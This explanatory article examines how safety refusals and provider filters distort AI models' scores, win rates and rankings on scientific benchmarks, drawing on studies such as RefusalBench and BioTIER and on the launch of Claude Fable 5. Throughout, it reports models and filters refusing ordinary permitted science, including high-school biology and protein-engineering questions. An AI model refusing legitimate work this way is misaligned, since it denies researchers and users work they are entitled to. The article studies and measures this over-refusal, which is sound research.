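# How safety refusals distort AI models' win rates on scientific benchmarks

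## What refusals, win rates and panels are

A benchmark is a standardised test of how well an AI system performs specific tasks. Companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks when making decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). On scientific benchmarks, especially in biology, some models now leave ordinary tasks unanswered because the tasks resemble something dangerous. Either the model refuses the task or a filter run by its developer blocks it. Whoever runs the benchmark must then decide how to score the unanswered tasks, and that decision can change the published score substantially.

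Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, gave several AI models the same 203 life-science tasks. In 79 of them, the model has to judge whether a dataset is fit to analyse. Claude Opus 5, made by Anthropic, scored 85.3 out of 100 on these 79 tasks. Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, answered only 63.3% of them and averaged 83.3 on those it answered, which makes the two models look nearly equal. The same answers from Fable 5 produce a different score if the unanswered tasks are included. Counting each unanswered task as zero lowers the score to about 53 (the exact figure depends on how these tasks are spread across research areas). Huang and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with Opus 5's recorded answers, which gave 81.9.

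### From a task to a score

A benchmark score is an average of the grades a model's answers receive on a set of tasks. In DISCERN, the model works as an agent, which means it can run code and take many steps on its own. It receives a real dataset in an isolated programming environment without internet access. Huang and colleagues planted a defect in some datasets and left others clean, without telling the model which are which. The model submits its code, the code's output and a written report. The grader gives some credit for noticing a defect and more for diagnosing it and handling it properly. On clean data, the model gets full credit only if it accepts the data as sound. The benchmark averages the task scores within each of eight research areas and gives the areas equal weight.

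Graders vary widely. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) requires a script that operates a laboratory robot, and a program checks whether the script runs and moves the right volumes of liquid. A multiple-choice exam needs only an answer key.

When a model refuses a task, the grader has no answer to grade, so the average must either include a score for the refusal or leave out the task. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test in chemistry, biology and materials science, counts blanks caused by a safety filter as incorrect and marks the affected models with an asterisk. This produces a refusal-as-failure score. Liu and colleagues drop refused attempts before averaging, which produces an answered-only score.

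An answered-only score means little without the model's coverage, the share of assigned tasks that it answers. Fable 5's coverage on the data-checking part of DISCERN is the 63.3% given above, but coverage can be much lower. When the biology software company LatchBio ran the successor model, Fable 5.1, on the TxBench-PP benchmark, the model answered 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio said it was quite difficult to compare Fable 5.1 numerically with Opus 5 across the company's benchmarks.

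### Win rates

Many publications report win rates instead of average scores. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model's result beats that of another model or a human, with a stated rule for ties. Win rates take three common forms.

The simplest win rate comes from giving two models the same tasks and counting how often each one wins. Anthropic reported one in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, a version with restricted access. Its scientists read molecular-biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 and from older models without knowing which model wrote each one, and they preferred those from Mythos 5 about 80% of the time. Judges can't compare two hypotheses if one model refused to write its own, so evaluators either leave refused tasks out of the count or score them as losses without a comparison.

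On a leaderboard with many models, a model's win rate is usually the share of the other models it beat on each task, averaged over all tasks. The forecasting benchmarks *fev-bench* (2025) and *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) both count a tie as half a win, while the definition in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) counts it as a full win. *fev-bench* proves that when a tie counts as half a win, ordering models by average win rate is the same as ordering them by average rank.

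A model's average win rate therefore depends on which other models it is compared with. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives an example. One model scores 10 on each of three tests and another scores 12, 12 and 8, so the second wins two tests out of three. Now add a third model that scores 9 on every test. The first model beats it on all three tests and the second beats it on only two, so the first two models now have the same average win rate, although their scores haven't changed.

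Missing results can also change a model's rank. In another example from the same paper, a model has win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets, for an average of 0.6. Leaving out the 0 raises its average to 0.9 and puts it ahead of a model that has a win rate of 0.8 on every dataset. An evaluator who drops a refused task can raise a model's average in the same way, but only if the model would have done badly on that task, which the evaluator can't tell from a missing score.

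Comparisons with human experts are usually reported as percentiles. Liu and colleagues paid biologists to attempt the ABC-Bench tasks, with up to five hours for each, and placed each model's average among the human scores. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 92nd percentile on a task about designing DNA fragments for assembly, ahead of about eleven of the twelve biologists who tried it. It also refused more than half of its attempts at that task, and the percentile counts only the attempts it didn't refuse. Liu and colleagues also left out two human submissions as incomplete. With twelve experts, each person accounts for about eight percentile points, so these figures are coarse even without refusals. They still get cited in other papers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites one of the best known, that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test matched to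 each expert's own sub-area.

### Panels

A panel is the set of models that an evaluator runs on the same tasks. Weidener and colleagues used a panel of 19 models, and DISCERN ranks eight. A panel-level estimate is any figure computed over the whole panel, such as a mean, a ranking, a best score or a trend over time. For example, Huang and colleagues report that agents earned a perfect score in 60.8% of the data-checking evaluations, which describes the panel as a whole rather than any single model.

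Refusals can also distort estimates of how difficult a question is. NIST, the US standards institute, estimated the difficulty of each question when it fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Such an estimate draws on the answers of all the models, so if the evaluator has recorded refusals as errors, a question that several filters block will look hard.

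Leaving a model out also affects the panel. Huang and colleagues excluded Fable 5 from the DISCERN ranking because its coverage was incomplete. The top score, 78.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is therefore the best among the models they ranked, and the 60.8% does not include Fable 5 either. The exclusion seems defensible, but a reader who sees only the headline figure would not know about it.

### Why models refuse

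A refusal is an outcome in which a task gets no full answer because the model or its provider treats it as a safety risk. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model refusals from blocks by a provider filter. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model refusal is one that the model writes or reaches in its reasoning. A provider filter is a separate system that blocks a request or a reply before, or regardless of, the model's decision. When the filter acts first, evaluators can observe model refusals only among the requests it lets through. Filters can also act later. LatchBio found that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, often once it had opened a data file.

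A model can also answer a question about a protein for one user and refuse it for another, because the safeguards depend on the account. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public behind classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse in areas including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 goes to a small group of approved users with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. At the launch, Anthropic also announced a programme in which selected biologists would get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

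When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This is called a fallback. Most evaluators use the programming interface, where a blocked request returns a refusal unless the evaluator has switched the fallback on, as the newsletter The Batch explained in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. These refusals cause many of the blanks in benchmark tables.

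Biology, chemistry and computer security set off these safeguards because so much of the knowledge in them is dual use, meaning that both legitimate researchers and attackers can use it. Anthropic gives the example of predicting how a genetic change affects a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists need this skill to work with the harmless viruses that deliver their treatments, but someone designing a dangerous virus could also use it. A filter can't directly detect the purpose of a request, so it has to rely on the text and the data.

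Many harmless tasks therefore look suspicious. Wintermute and colleagues describe one that asks for small proteins that bind to a toxin in cobra venom, the kind of work that leads to antivenoms, and note that the word "toxin" alone could trigger a refusal. A dual-use-adjacent task is a legitimate task whose words or methods resemble those of harmful work, and almost any biology benchmark will include some. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that Fable 5 would, for now, hand over most requests in biology and chemistry.

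### Refusals, abstentions and wrong answers

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 on PubMedQA, a set of 1,000 questions about biomedical research abstracts. Fable 5 got 650 right and 150 wrong, and it refused 200. The older Opus 4.8 got 752 right and refused none. Fable 5 therefore scored lower than Opus 4.8 on all questions (65.0% against 75.2%) but higher on the questions each model answered (81.3% against 75.2%).

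Okonkwo and colleagues argue that refusing and being confidently wrong are different failures, and that merging them discards what matters most to someone deciding whether to deploy the model. They are surely right about deployment, since a wrong diagnosis can do harm that a refusal does not. But a researcher who needed one of those 200 answers went without it whether the model refused or was wrong, and the case for counting refusals against a model is based on this.

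Abstention means declining to answer because of uncertainty or weak evidence rather than safety concerns. Scientists often abstain, and a good benchmark may reward it. DISCERN gives credit for correctly answering that the evidence cannot settle whether a dataset is faulty. In its hypothesis-writing part, it gives partial credit for proposing nothing if the model justifies that choice. Fable 5's refusals on the same benchmark earn no score, so the same table includes both credited abstentions and unscored refusals.

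Abstention can also make a model more useful than its accuracy suggests. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined about a fifth of the questions in *AusClinBench* (2026), which covers Australian clinical policy, but it made confident errors at a lower rate than ten models with higher accuracy. Clinical policy questions seem unlikely to trigger a safety filter, so most of the declined questions were probably abstentions, though some may have resulted from how the test was delivered to the model.

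Weidener and colleagues describe the contrast as one between "cannot" and "should not", a distinction they take from earlier work on refusals. A thin or empty attempt is a refusal only if safety is the reason for it. Real outputs do not always fit clearly into one category. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) includes a category for incapability that looks like refusal. The reverse confusion is also possible. On 20 of the 181 DISCERN tasks that call for data work, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 returned without running any code, and Huang and colleagues kept those tasks in its score as ordinary attempts.

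### What the score is for

Whether a blank should count as zero depends on what the benchmark score is for. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators fix the purpose before running anything, since it affects the choice of benchmark, the scoring and the reporting. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. Three purposes matter for refusals.

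One aim of an evaluation is to learn what the model can do. The relevant measure is then the full-attempt score, the score a model would get if it attempted every task. For this purpose, a refusal is missing data, and scoring it as zero is a guess, usually a bad one for a strong model. The network's guidance accordingly allows evaluators who want the upper bound of a capability to revise the test prompts to reduce refusals, provided they document each change.

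A benchmark can also measure what a user of the public product gets. For that purpose, refusals and answers from a fallback model both count as results. The Batch calls this a "practical" evaluation, as opposed to a "pure" one of the model alone, and cites figures from the testing company Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first score fairly describes the product for customers who have the fallback, and the second does so for customers who don't, but neither isolates what Fable 5 could do alone. The Batch also objects that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so any practical score may go out of date.

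The remaining purpose is to learn how well the safeguards separate requests that should be refused from those that should be answered, and an accuracy score is nearly useless for this. BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts its prompts by whether a model ought to answer them and checks whether it does. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), any response that addresses the request in substance counts as an answer, even if the biology in it is wrong, so a model that is poor at science could still get full marks.

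There is also no single correct rate of refusal. Wintermute and colleagues hold that a consumer assistant open to everyone should not have to meet the same standard as a controlled platform for verified life scientists. How to interpret a score also depends on what it is used for. According to Anthropic's documentation of Fable 5's testing, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers catch the requests and Opus 4.8 answers them. That result accurately describes the product for a customer and gives Anthropic evidence that the safeguard works, but it would seriously underestimate the underlying model's ability.

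## Which scientific tasks models refuse, and how the pattern shifts

Some AI models refuse almost no biology prompts, while others refuse most of them. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on RefusalBench, a set of 141 prompts about designing or analysing proteins. (An unrelated benchmark from 2025 has the same name.) Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of the time, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94.6%. Seven models refused at least 46% of the time, eleven refused less than 9%, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini fell in between, at 20.7%. An evaluator who tests only low-refusal models may never notice that refusals can be a problem.

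### The same task with a different protein

RefusalBench has 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of work, such as designing a small protein that binds tightly to a target, and only the target changes. In the benign version, the target is an ordinary human protein. In the borderline version, it comes from an organism that laboratories handle at the second-highest level of containment, or from one that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. In the dual-use version, it is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. Each model received every prompt five times, and a jury of other language models labelled the replies. If a model answers the benign version but refuses the dual-use version, the target must be the reason, because the task is the same.

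The average refusal rate across all the models rose from 20.0% on benign prompts to 33.6% on borderline ones and 41.8% on dual-use ones, but individual models differed a great deal. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused benign prompts 3.0% of the time and dual-use ones 81.7% of the time. Kimi K2.6 refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones (91.5% against 95.3%), and GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts slightly more often than borderline ones (57.9% against 51.9%).

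Weidener and colleagues summarise how well each model's refusals separate dual-use prompts from benign ones using Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign prompt scores 1, and a model that refuses both at the same rate scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals. Kimi K2.6 had the most refusals and a J of 0.038.

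J is an imperfect measure of good judgement because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success. These prompts are labelled risky because of their target, even though the work has a legitimate research context. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 prompts with no legitimate purpose, whose text they withhold. Seven models refused these every time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts, so their near-perfect coverage of ordinary biology probably reflects weak safeguards more than good judgement.

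The type of task also matters, even when the target is harmless. Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein, 33.9% of requests to design a binder for one and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the types of task in advance by how directly someone could act on the output, and the refusal rates followed that ranking closely. They could not rule out that certain words alone triggered the filters. GPT-5.5 had a different pattern, refusing 97% of prompts about writing bioinformatics scripts, while three of the Anthropic models refused a little under half. Two models with similar overall refusal rates can therefore refuse different tasks, which makes it hard to compare their scores on only the tasks they answered.

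### How large is the provider effect?

Anthropic's models refused 93.1% of borderline prompts, compared with 16.5% for the other models. Weidener and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with a logistic regression that held the type of task and the risk tier constant. They found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models (odds ratio 21.03). The odds are the number of refusals divided by the number of other replies, so a refusal rate of 90% means odds of 9. The country a model came from had no detectable effect, though the panel of models was too small to detect a moderate one.

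The odds ratio of 21 averages over very different situations, and it doesn't mean that Anthropic's models refused 21 times as often. The raw refusal rates give an odds ratio of about 5 on benign prompts (43.8% against 12.9%) and about 68 on borderline ones. On dual-use prompts the ratio has no finite value, because Anthropic's models refused every time. The benign figure is the most relevant to a benchmark of ordinary science.

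The 95% confidence interval around 21.03 depends heavily on how it is calculated. Weidener and colleagues first allowed for similarity between replies to the same prompt, which gave an interval from 14.58 to 30.34. When they then allowed for similarity between replies from the same model, the interval widened to between 5.70 and 77.55.

The second interval is wider because it clusters replies by model, which treats all of a model's replies as related. The regression used 12,684 replies, but they came from only 18 models, four of them Anthropic's. (Weidener and colleagues left out the nineteenth model because it had a different jury.) Another hundred replies from Claude Opus 4.6 would improve the estimate for that model but reveal almost nothing about how a different Anthropic model behaves, so the effective sample is much closer to 18 than to 12,684. Weidener and colleagues call the wider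 interval the honest answer. Even that interval may be too narrow, because clustering tends to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters, and three of the four Anthropic models had almost identical refusal rates. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its size is known only roughly.

The effect was also measured on Anthropic's service, which includes its filters, so it may not come from the models themselves. On the 15 prompts with no legitimate purpose, every Anthropic refusal was a filter block. In a side experiment, Weidener and colleagues varied the general instructions that come before each prompt. The overall refusal rates of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly when the instructions told them to refuse if in doubt. A filter that works independently of the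 instructions would produce this difference.

### Why routine work is refused more than hidden hazards

RefusalBench prompts ask for a single written reply. Wintermute and colleagues tested agents, for which a refusal at any step can end the whole task. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks for BioSecBench-Refusal, each linked to a published study where it would have been relevant. They also wrote 46 fictional tasks that conceal a biosecurity hazard. Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times on each of 16 configurations. Each configuration combines a model with a harness, the software that lets the model run code and use files.

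Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the concealed hazards.

The pattern probably depends on where the warning signs appear. A routine task may mention a pathogen or immune evasion in its first sentence, while a concealed-hazard task is worded plainly and its danger becomes clear only when someone analyses the attached data. A provider filter that judges the wording of a request will block the routine task and let the hazardous one through. In most configurations, the filter caused more refusals than the model did. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%, so the filter accounted for about ten in eleven of those refusals.

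Wintermute and colleagues also found that configurations which refused more routine tasks refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. They take this to mean that a single trigger, the surface text, causes both kinds of refusal. The 16 configurations provide less evidence for the correlation than their number suggests, because they contain only ten different models and half of them run one of Anthropic's. The interval in RefusalBench widened for the same reason.

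The experts also wrote the hazardous tasks to get past superficial screening, which partly explains why models refused them less often. The result still shows that a refusal is poor evidence that a task was dangerous, which matters when deciding how to score the refusal. It doesn't show that models refuse openly dangerous requests less often than routine ones, and results on the RefusalBench control prompts suggest the opposite for the models with strong safeguards.

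Asking models to assess the risk doesn't clearly solve the problem. In a second version of the test, Wintermute and colleagues asked each agent only to judge whether a task should be accepted. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. But in one harness, GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter had already blocked. The researchers describe the results as preliminary because the filters left so few decisions to the models.

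### Refusals near the boundary of risk

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by fifteen experts, running each prompt ten times per model. The prompts fall into three risk tiers. The top tier has 249 prompts about the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse for everyone except vetted safety testers. The middle tier has 149 prompts about dual-use research, which models should answer only for verified researchers. The bottom tier has 144 benign prompts, which models should always answer.

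On the two hazardous tiers, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign tier. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's models. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

The benign tier has 24 themes with six prompts each. Ten themes are deliberately close to the boundary of risk, such as how pathogens evolve, how biosafety rules work and the diplomatic history of biological weapons. The other fourteen cover subjects like biochemistry and stem cells. Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 benign prompts in at least seven of ten runs, including 23 from the boundary themes. It refused 38% of the boundary prompts that often, compared with 12% of the other benign prompts. For Opus 4.7, the shares were 35% and 8%.

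SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* interprets these refusals as misjudgements of borderline risks rather than blanket blocking, and concludes that defining the boundary more clearly would fix many of them. The figures mostly support this. But Sonnet 4.6 also refused three of the six prompts on protein engineering, which Marshall and colleagues class as ordinary biology. Many scientific benchmarks include that kind of work, so evaluators can't assume that leaving out questions about pathogens will prevent refusals.

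Models also fail to refuse some dangerous prompts. The four models that refused hazardous prompts most often still answered between 50% and 83% of those in one high-risk theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme.

### The benchmarks disagree about the same models

Several models appear in both RefusalBench and BioTIER, and their results are surprisingly different. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused. The BioTIER figures are from each model's first run.

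| Model | RefusalBench, benign | BioTIER, benign | RefusalBench, dual-use | BioTIER, hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% | 100% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less | 87.7% | 67.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 2–5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | about 2% or less | 17.0% | 45.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | about 2% or less | 95.3% | under 30% |

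GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the benign prompts in RefusalBench and almost none of those in BioTIER. Much of this gap probably comes from the prompts themselves, since RefusalBench's are requests for protein-design plans, while BioTIER's benign prompts are mostly short, fairly conceptual questions. Evaluators therefore can't apply one benchmark's refusal rate to another, even within biology.

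Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model in RefusalBench, yet in BioTIER it was among the more permissive models and answered most of the prompts that experts had chosen for being dangerous. Its weights are public, so Moonshot AI can't have changed a downloaded copy between May and June. The difference must come from something else, such as the prompts, the instructions, the grading or the hosting service, but the two studies don't contain enough information to identify the cause.

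### Fable 5 at launch

Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with much broader filters than any model in those studies. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it while the company kept working on the filter. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

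Reports of how often this happened vary widely because they measure different things. Anthropic stated at launch that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions across all uses of the model. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that another model answered about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Vals AI saw nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. All of these figures can be correct, but only the one from Vals AI is useful for predicting what would happen on a biology benchmark.

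*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, found that Fable 5's safety classifier blocked ordinary science questions. The test used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, as well as 11 of 15 in virology and 8 of 15 in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

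The author emphasises that high-school biology did worse than virology. With so few questions, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. But the result is strong evidence of blanket blocking at launch, which is very different from the boundary errors in BioTIER. Computer security had no blocks, although Vals AI found nearly 100% refusals in that area. The security filter may react to practical tasks but not to textbook questions.

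In the same test, 9 of 15 college chemistry questions were blocked, including one on infrared spectroscopy. There is otherwise much less evidence on chemistry than on biology. Anthropic's filters covered both subjects at launch, but its later figures on loosening them cover only biology. Weidener and colleagues cite a 2025 study of questions about controlled substances in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of prompts and a Mistral model attempted them all. That study tested only four models, all now old, and did not match harmless prompts with risky ones. These results suggest that refusals differ between providers in chemistry as they do in biology, but they don't show how large the differences are in current models or which kinds of chemistry they affect most.

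### The August change

Users quickly noticed the blocks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes sessions that stopped partway through a task and a joke that the model wouldn't explain how babies are made. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

Anthropic did this by retraining the filter, which learns from written rules about which content to allow. With advice from outside experts, Anthropic's staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then produced new training data from them. The filter still has what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless. A margin like this would produce the kind of refusals that Marshall and colleagues found near the boundary in other Claude models.

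The 85% figure describes the questions that Anthropic's users ask, many of which are about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Anthropic kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The improvement on a benchmark of research tasks could therefore have been much smaller. Fable 5.1's very low coverage on LatchBio's TxBench-PP is consistent with this.

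The model that answers blocked requests also changed during the summer, from Opus 4.8 to the stronger Opus 5. A score that includes these replacement answers could have risen between June and August even if Fable 5 and its filter had stayed the same.

### Other models change too

Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, using the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed at about 95%. None of Gemini's refusals came from a provider filter in May, but almost all of them did in July, so Google had evidently added or tightened a filter without changing the model's name.

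These shifts also cast some doubt on BioTIER's ranking. BioTIER first tested the 52 models between 6 April and 24 June. If a model can move by 12 to 28 points within weeks, small differences between models tested two months apart are unreliable. The extremes of the ranking are more reliable, since no shift of that size would bring DeepSeek-V3.1 near Sonnet 4.6.

The handling of benign prompts can be unstable too, although it barely changed in the July runs. SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 benign prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, a rise from about 54 prompts to about 82. The model kept refusing almost all of the hazardous prompts. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell over the same autumn, from 88.5% in early October to about 80%. SecureBio traced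 both changes to the provider filters.

A score of 37.3% is also far below the original study's lowest score of 76.3%. SecureBio wrote at the time that refusing legitimate science was, for now, a problem for a minority of models. That may still be true, but the problem has become much more serious for the affected models.

Predicting a model's refusals from its predecessor's is also risky. Weidener and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, both refusing about 33% of benign prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, with no gain on dual-use prompts because the earlier versions already refused all of them. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic considered Opus 5 less dangerous in biology and chemistry than Fable 5, so Opus 5 did not hand over questions in those areas to another model. Anthropic then gave Opus 5.5 safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.1, and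 it refused most of BioTIER's benign questions.

### A result needs a date and an access route

The same model name can refer to systems with different filters. Fable 5 results from June and late August come from two such systems, and treating them as comparable could make a change in the filter look like a change in scientific ability.

The access route also matters, because fallbacks and safeguards differ between products and accounts. In the MMLU test, which ran through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, blocked questions returned an error instead of a fallback answer. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to some of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. A verified biologist who tries to reproduce a published refusal rate could therefore get a much lower one, even if both are correct.

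The filter can also change during a long evaluation. Opus 5.5's jump happened within seven days, and a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks can take longer than that. Evaluators should report the first and last dates of their runs, the access route and the type of account. They can also repeat a few of the earliest prompts at the end. If the model now answers prompts it refused at the start, the filter may have changed, and the evaluator should repeat more of the early runs before averaging them with the later ones.

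## Telling a refusal from a wrong answer

A refusal can count as an ordinary failure in the results even if nobody decided that it should. Inspect, a program for running AI evaluations, sends refused tasks to the grader by default. According to *Fallbacks*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect, these tasks typically score zero and look exactly like genuine failures.

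To tell refusals from wrong answers, an evaluator has to save each complete response with the provider's status code, classify the outcomes, check some of the classifications by hand and store them with the score.

### Saving the response

A refusal is often marked outside the response text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a filter blocks one of its recent models, the response has status code 200, the web's standard code for success, and a separate field called the stop reason is set to "refusal". The text is often empty, so software that checks only for error codes will record a blank answer.

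Evaluators should also save the field that gives the block's category, though some blocks have none. Besides biology and cybersecurity, the categories include requests that could help build competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts on commercial grounds, and requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning. A benchmark prompt that tells the model to fill in a scratchpad before answering could set off the reasoning filter on a harmless chemistry question. An evaluator who saved only the stop reason would then wrongly conclude that the model was blocked because of the chemistry.

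Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about refusals that the model writes itself. One table lists them as ordinary text with no special stop reason. According to the billing guide for Fable 5, they carry the same stop reason as filter blocks, and the category shows which filter acted. It is safest to check both the stop reason and the text.

Anthropic's filters also check files and search results, so a block can come partway through a task and may leave partial output. Anthropic advises users to discard it, but an evaluator should keep a copy, because it shows how far the agent got.

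### Sorting the outcomes

| Outcome | Identifying sign | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Filter block | A refusal code or standard refusal message from the provider, often with no text | Empty output |
| Written refusal | A normal reply that declines the task and gives a safety reason | Wrong answer |
| Partial answer citing safety | Some of the required work, with a safety reason for leaving out the rest | Weak but complete answer |
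| Silent fallback | Another model's name in the response or usage record, with nothing in the answer text to show the switch | Answer from the requested model |
| Abstention | An "I don't know" option, or a reply that cites uncertainty or weak evidence | Written refusal |
| Technical failure | An error code for a timeout, rate limit, overload or invalid request, or a crash in the test software | Filter block |
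| Empty output | No answer, no refusal code, no error and no stated reason | Filter block |
| Wrong answer | A complete answer with none of the signs above, which the grader marks as incorrect | Written refusal, if it contains a safety warning |

Provider signals are the most objective evidence, so it makes sense to look for them before interpreting the text. In BioSecBench-Refusal, Wintermute and colleagues first used a fixed program to label each run as a provider block, a software error or a genuine attempt. A judge model then read the full record of each genuine attempt and marked those in which the agent had declined.

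Wintermute and colleagues' program recognised Anthropic's blocks by the stop reason, and those from OpenAI and xAI by standard phrases such as "Content violates usage guidelines". Matching phrases stops working if a provider rewords them, which can happen at any time. They state that all four providers they tested use filters, but they don't list a way to recognise Google's blocks. Such a list also goes out of date when a provider changes its filter, as Google evidently did with Gemini between the two BioTIER runs.

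Empty outputs need their own category because nobody knows what caused them. Of the 5,136 runs in BioSecBench-Refusal, 509 produced no usable output. Wintermute and colleagues kept these runs in the denominator and counted them as not blocked. If all of them were undetected refusals, the overall refusal rate would be about ten percentage points higher.

Abstentions are easier to identify when the test includes an option to decline. For the second version of its Decision Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) added this option, worded in ten different ways, to its multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A model's choice to decline doesn't show its reason, though. If a model declined mostly on virology questions, some of those abstentions might be refusals.

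### Provider blocks and model refusals

*Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced Artificial Analysis' Safety Index, separates refusals by the provider's API from refusals by the model. The Index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' services, which may apply filters, and ran open-weight models locally without a separate safety classifier.

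Every refusal by an open-weight model in the Index is therefore a model refusal, while a proprietary model's total can include both kinds. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that a proprietary model had better safety training when its filter had produced the extra refusals. The results for an open-weight model may also differ from what customers get through a hosting company that adds a filter. In RefusalBench, when Amazon's cloud service returned a content-filter notice instead of a reply, Weidener and colleagues recorded a direct refusal without sending the notice to the judges.

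The Index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, so its split between filters and models may not hold for ordinary science. Evaluators need to measure the split on their own scientific benchmarks.

### Where partial answers belong

Liu and colleagues count an ABC-Bench attempt as a refusal if the provider returns a refusal error. They also count it if the submission is missing or partial and a language model reading the transcript finds that the agent cited safety. Under this rule, a complete robot script with a biosafety warning at the top is an answer, while a missing script with no mention of safety is a failure.

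The rule depends on the agent stating its reasons. If an agent skipped a step because of safety concerns but didn't say so, the attempt would look like poor work, and no rule based on transcripts can reliably catch that.

RefusalBench handles partial answers differently. Its judges gave every reply one of five labels, and Weidener and colleagues added up the labels in three ways:

| Label | Share of replies | Strict count | Inclusive count | Lenient count |
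|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 52.8% | | | |
| Partial compliance | 15.8% | | | Yes |
| Indirect refusal | 1.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct refusal | 29.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
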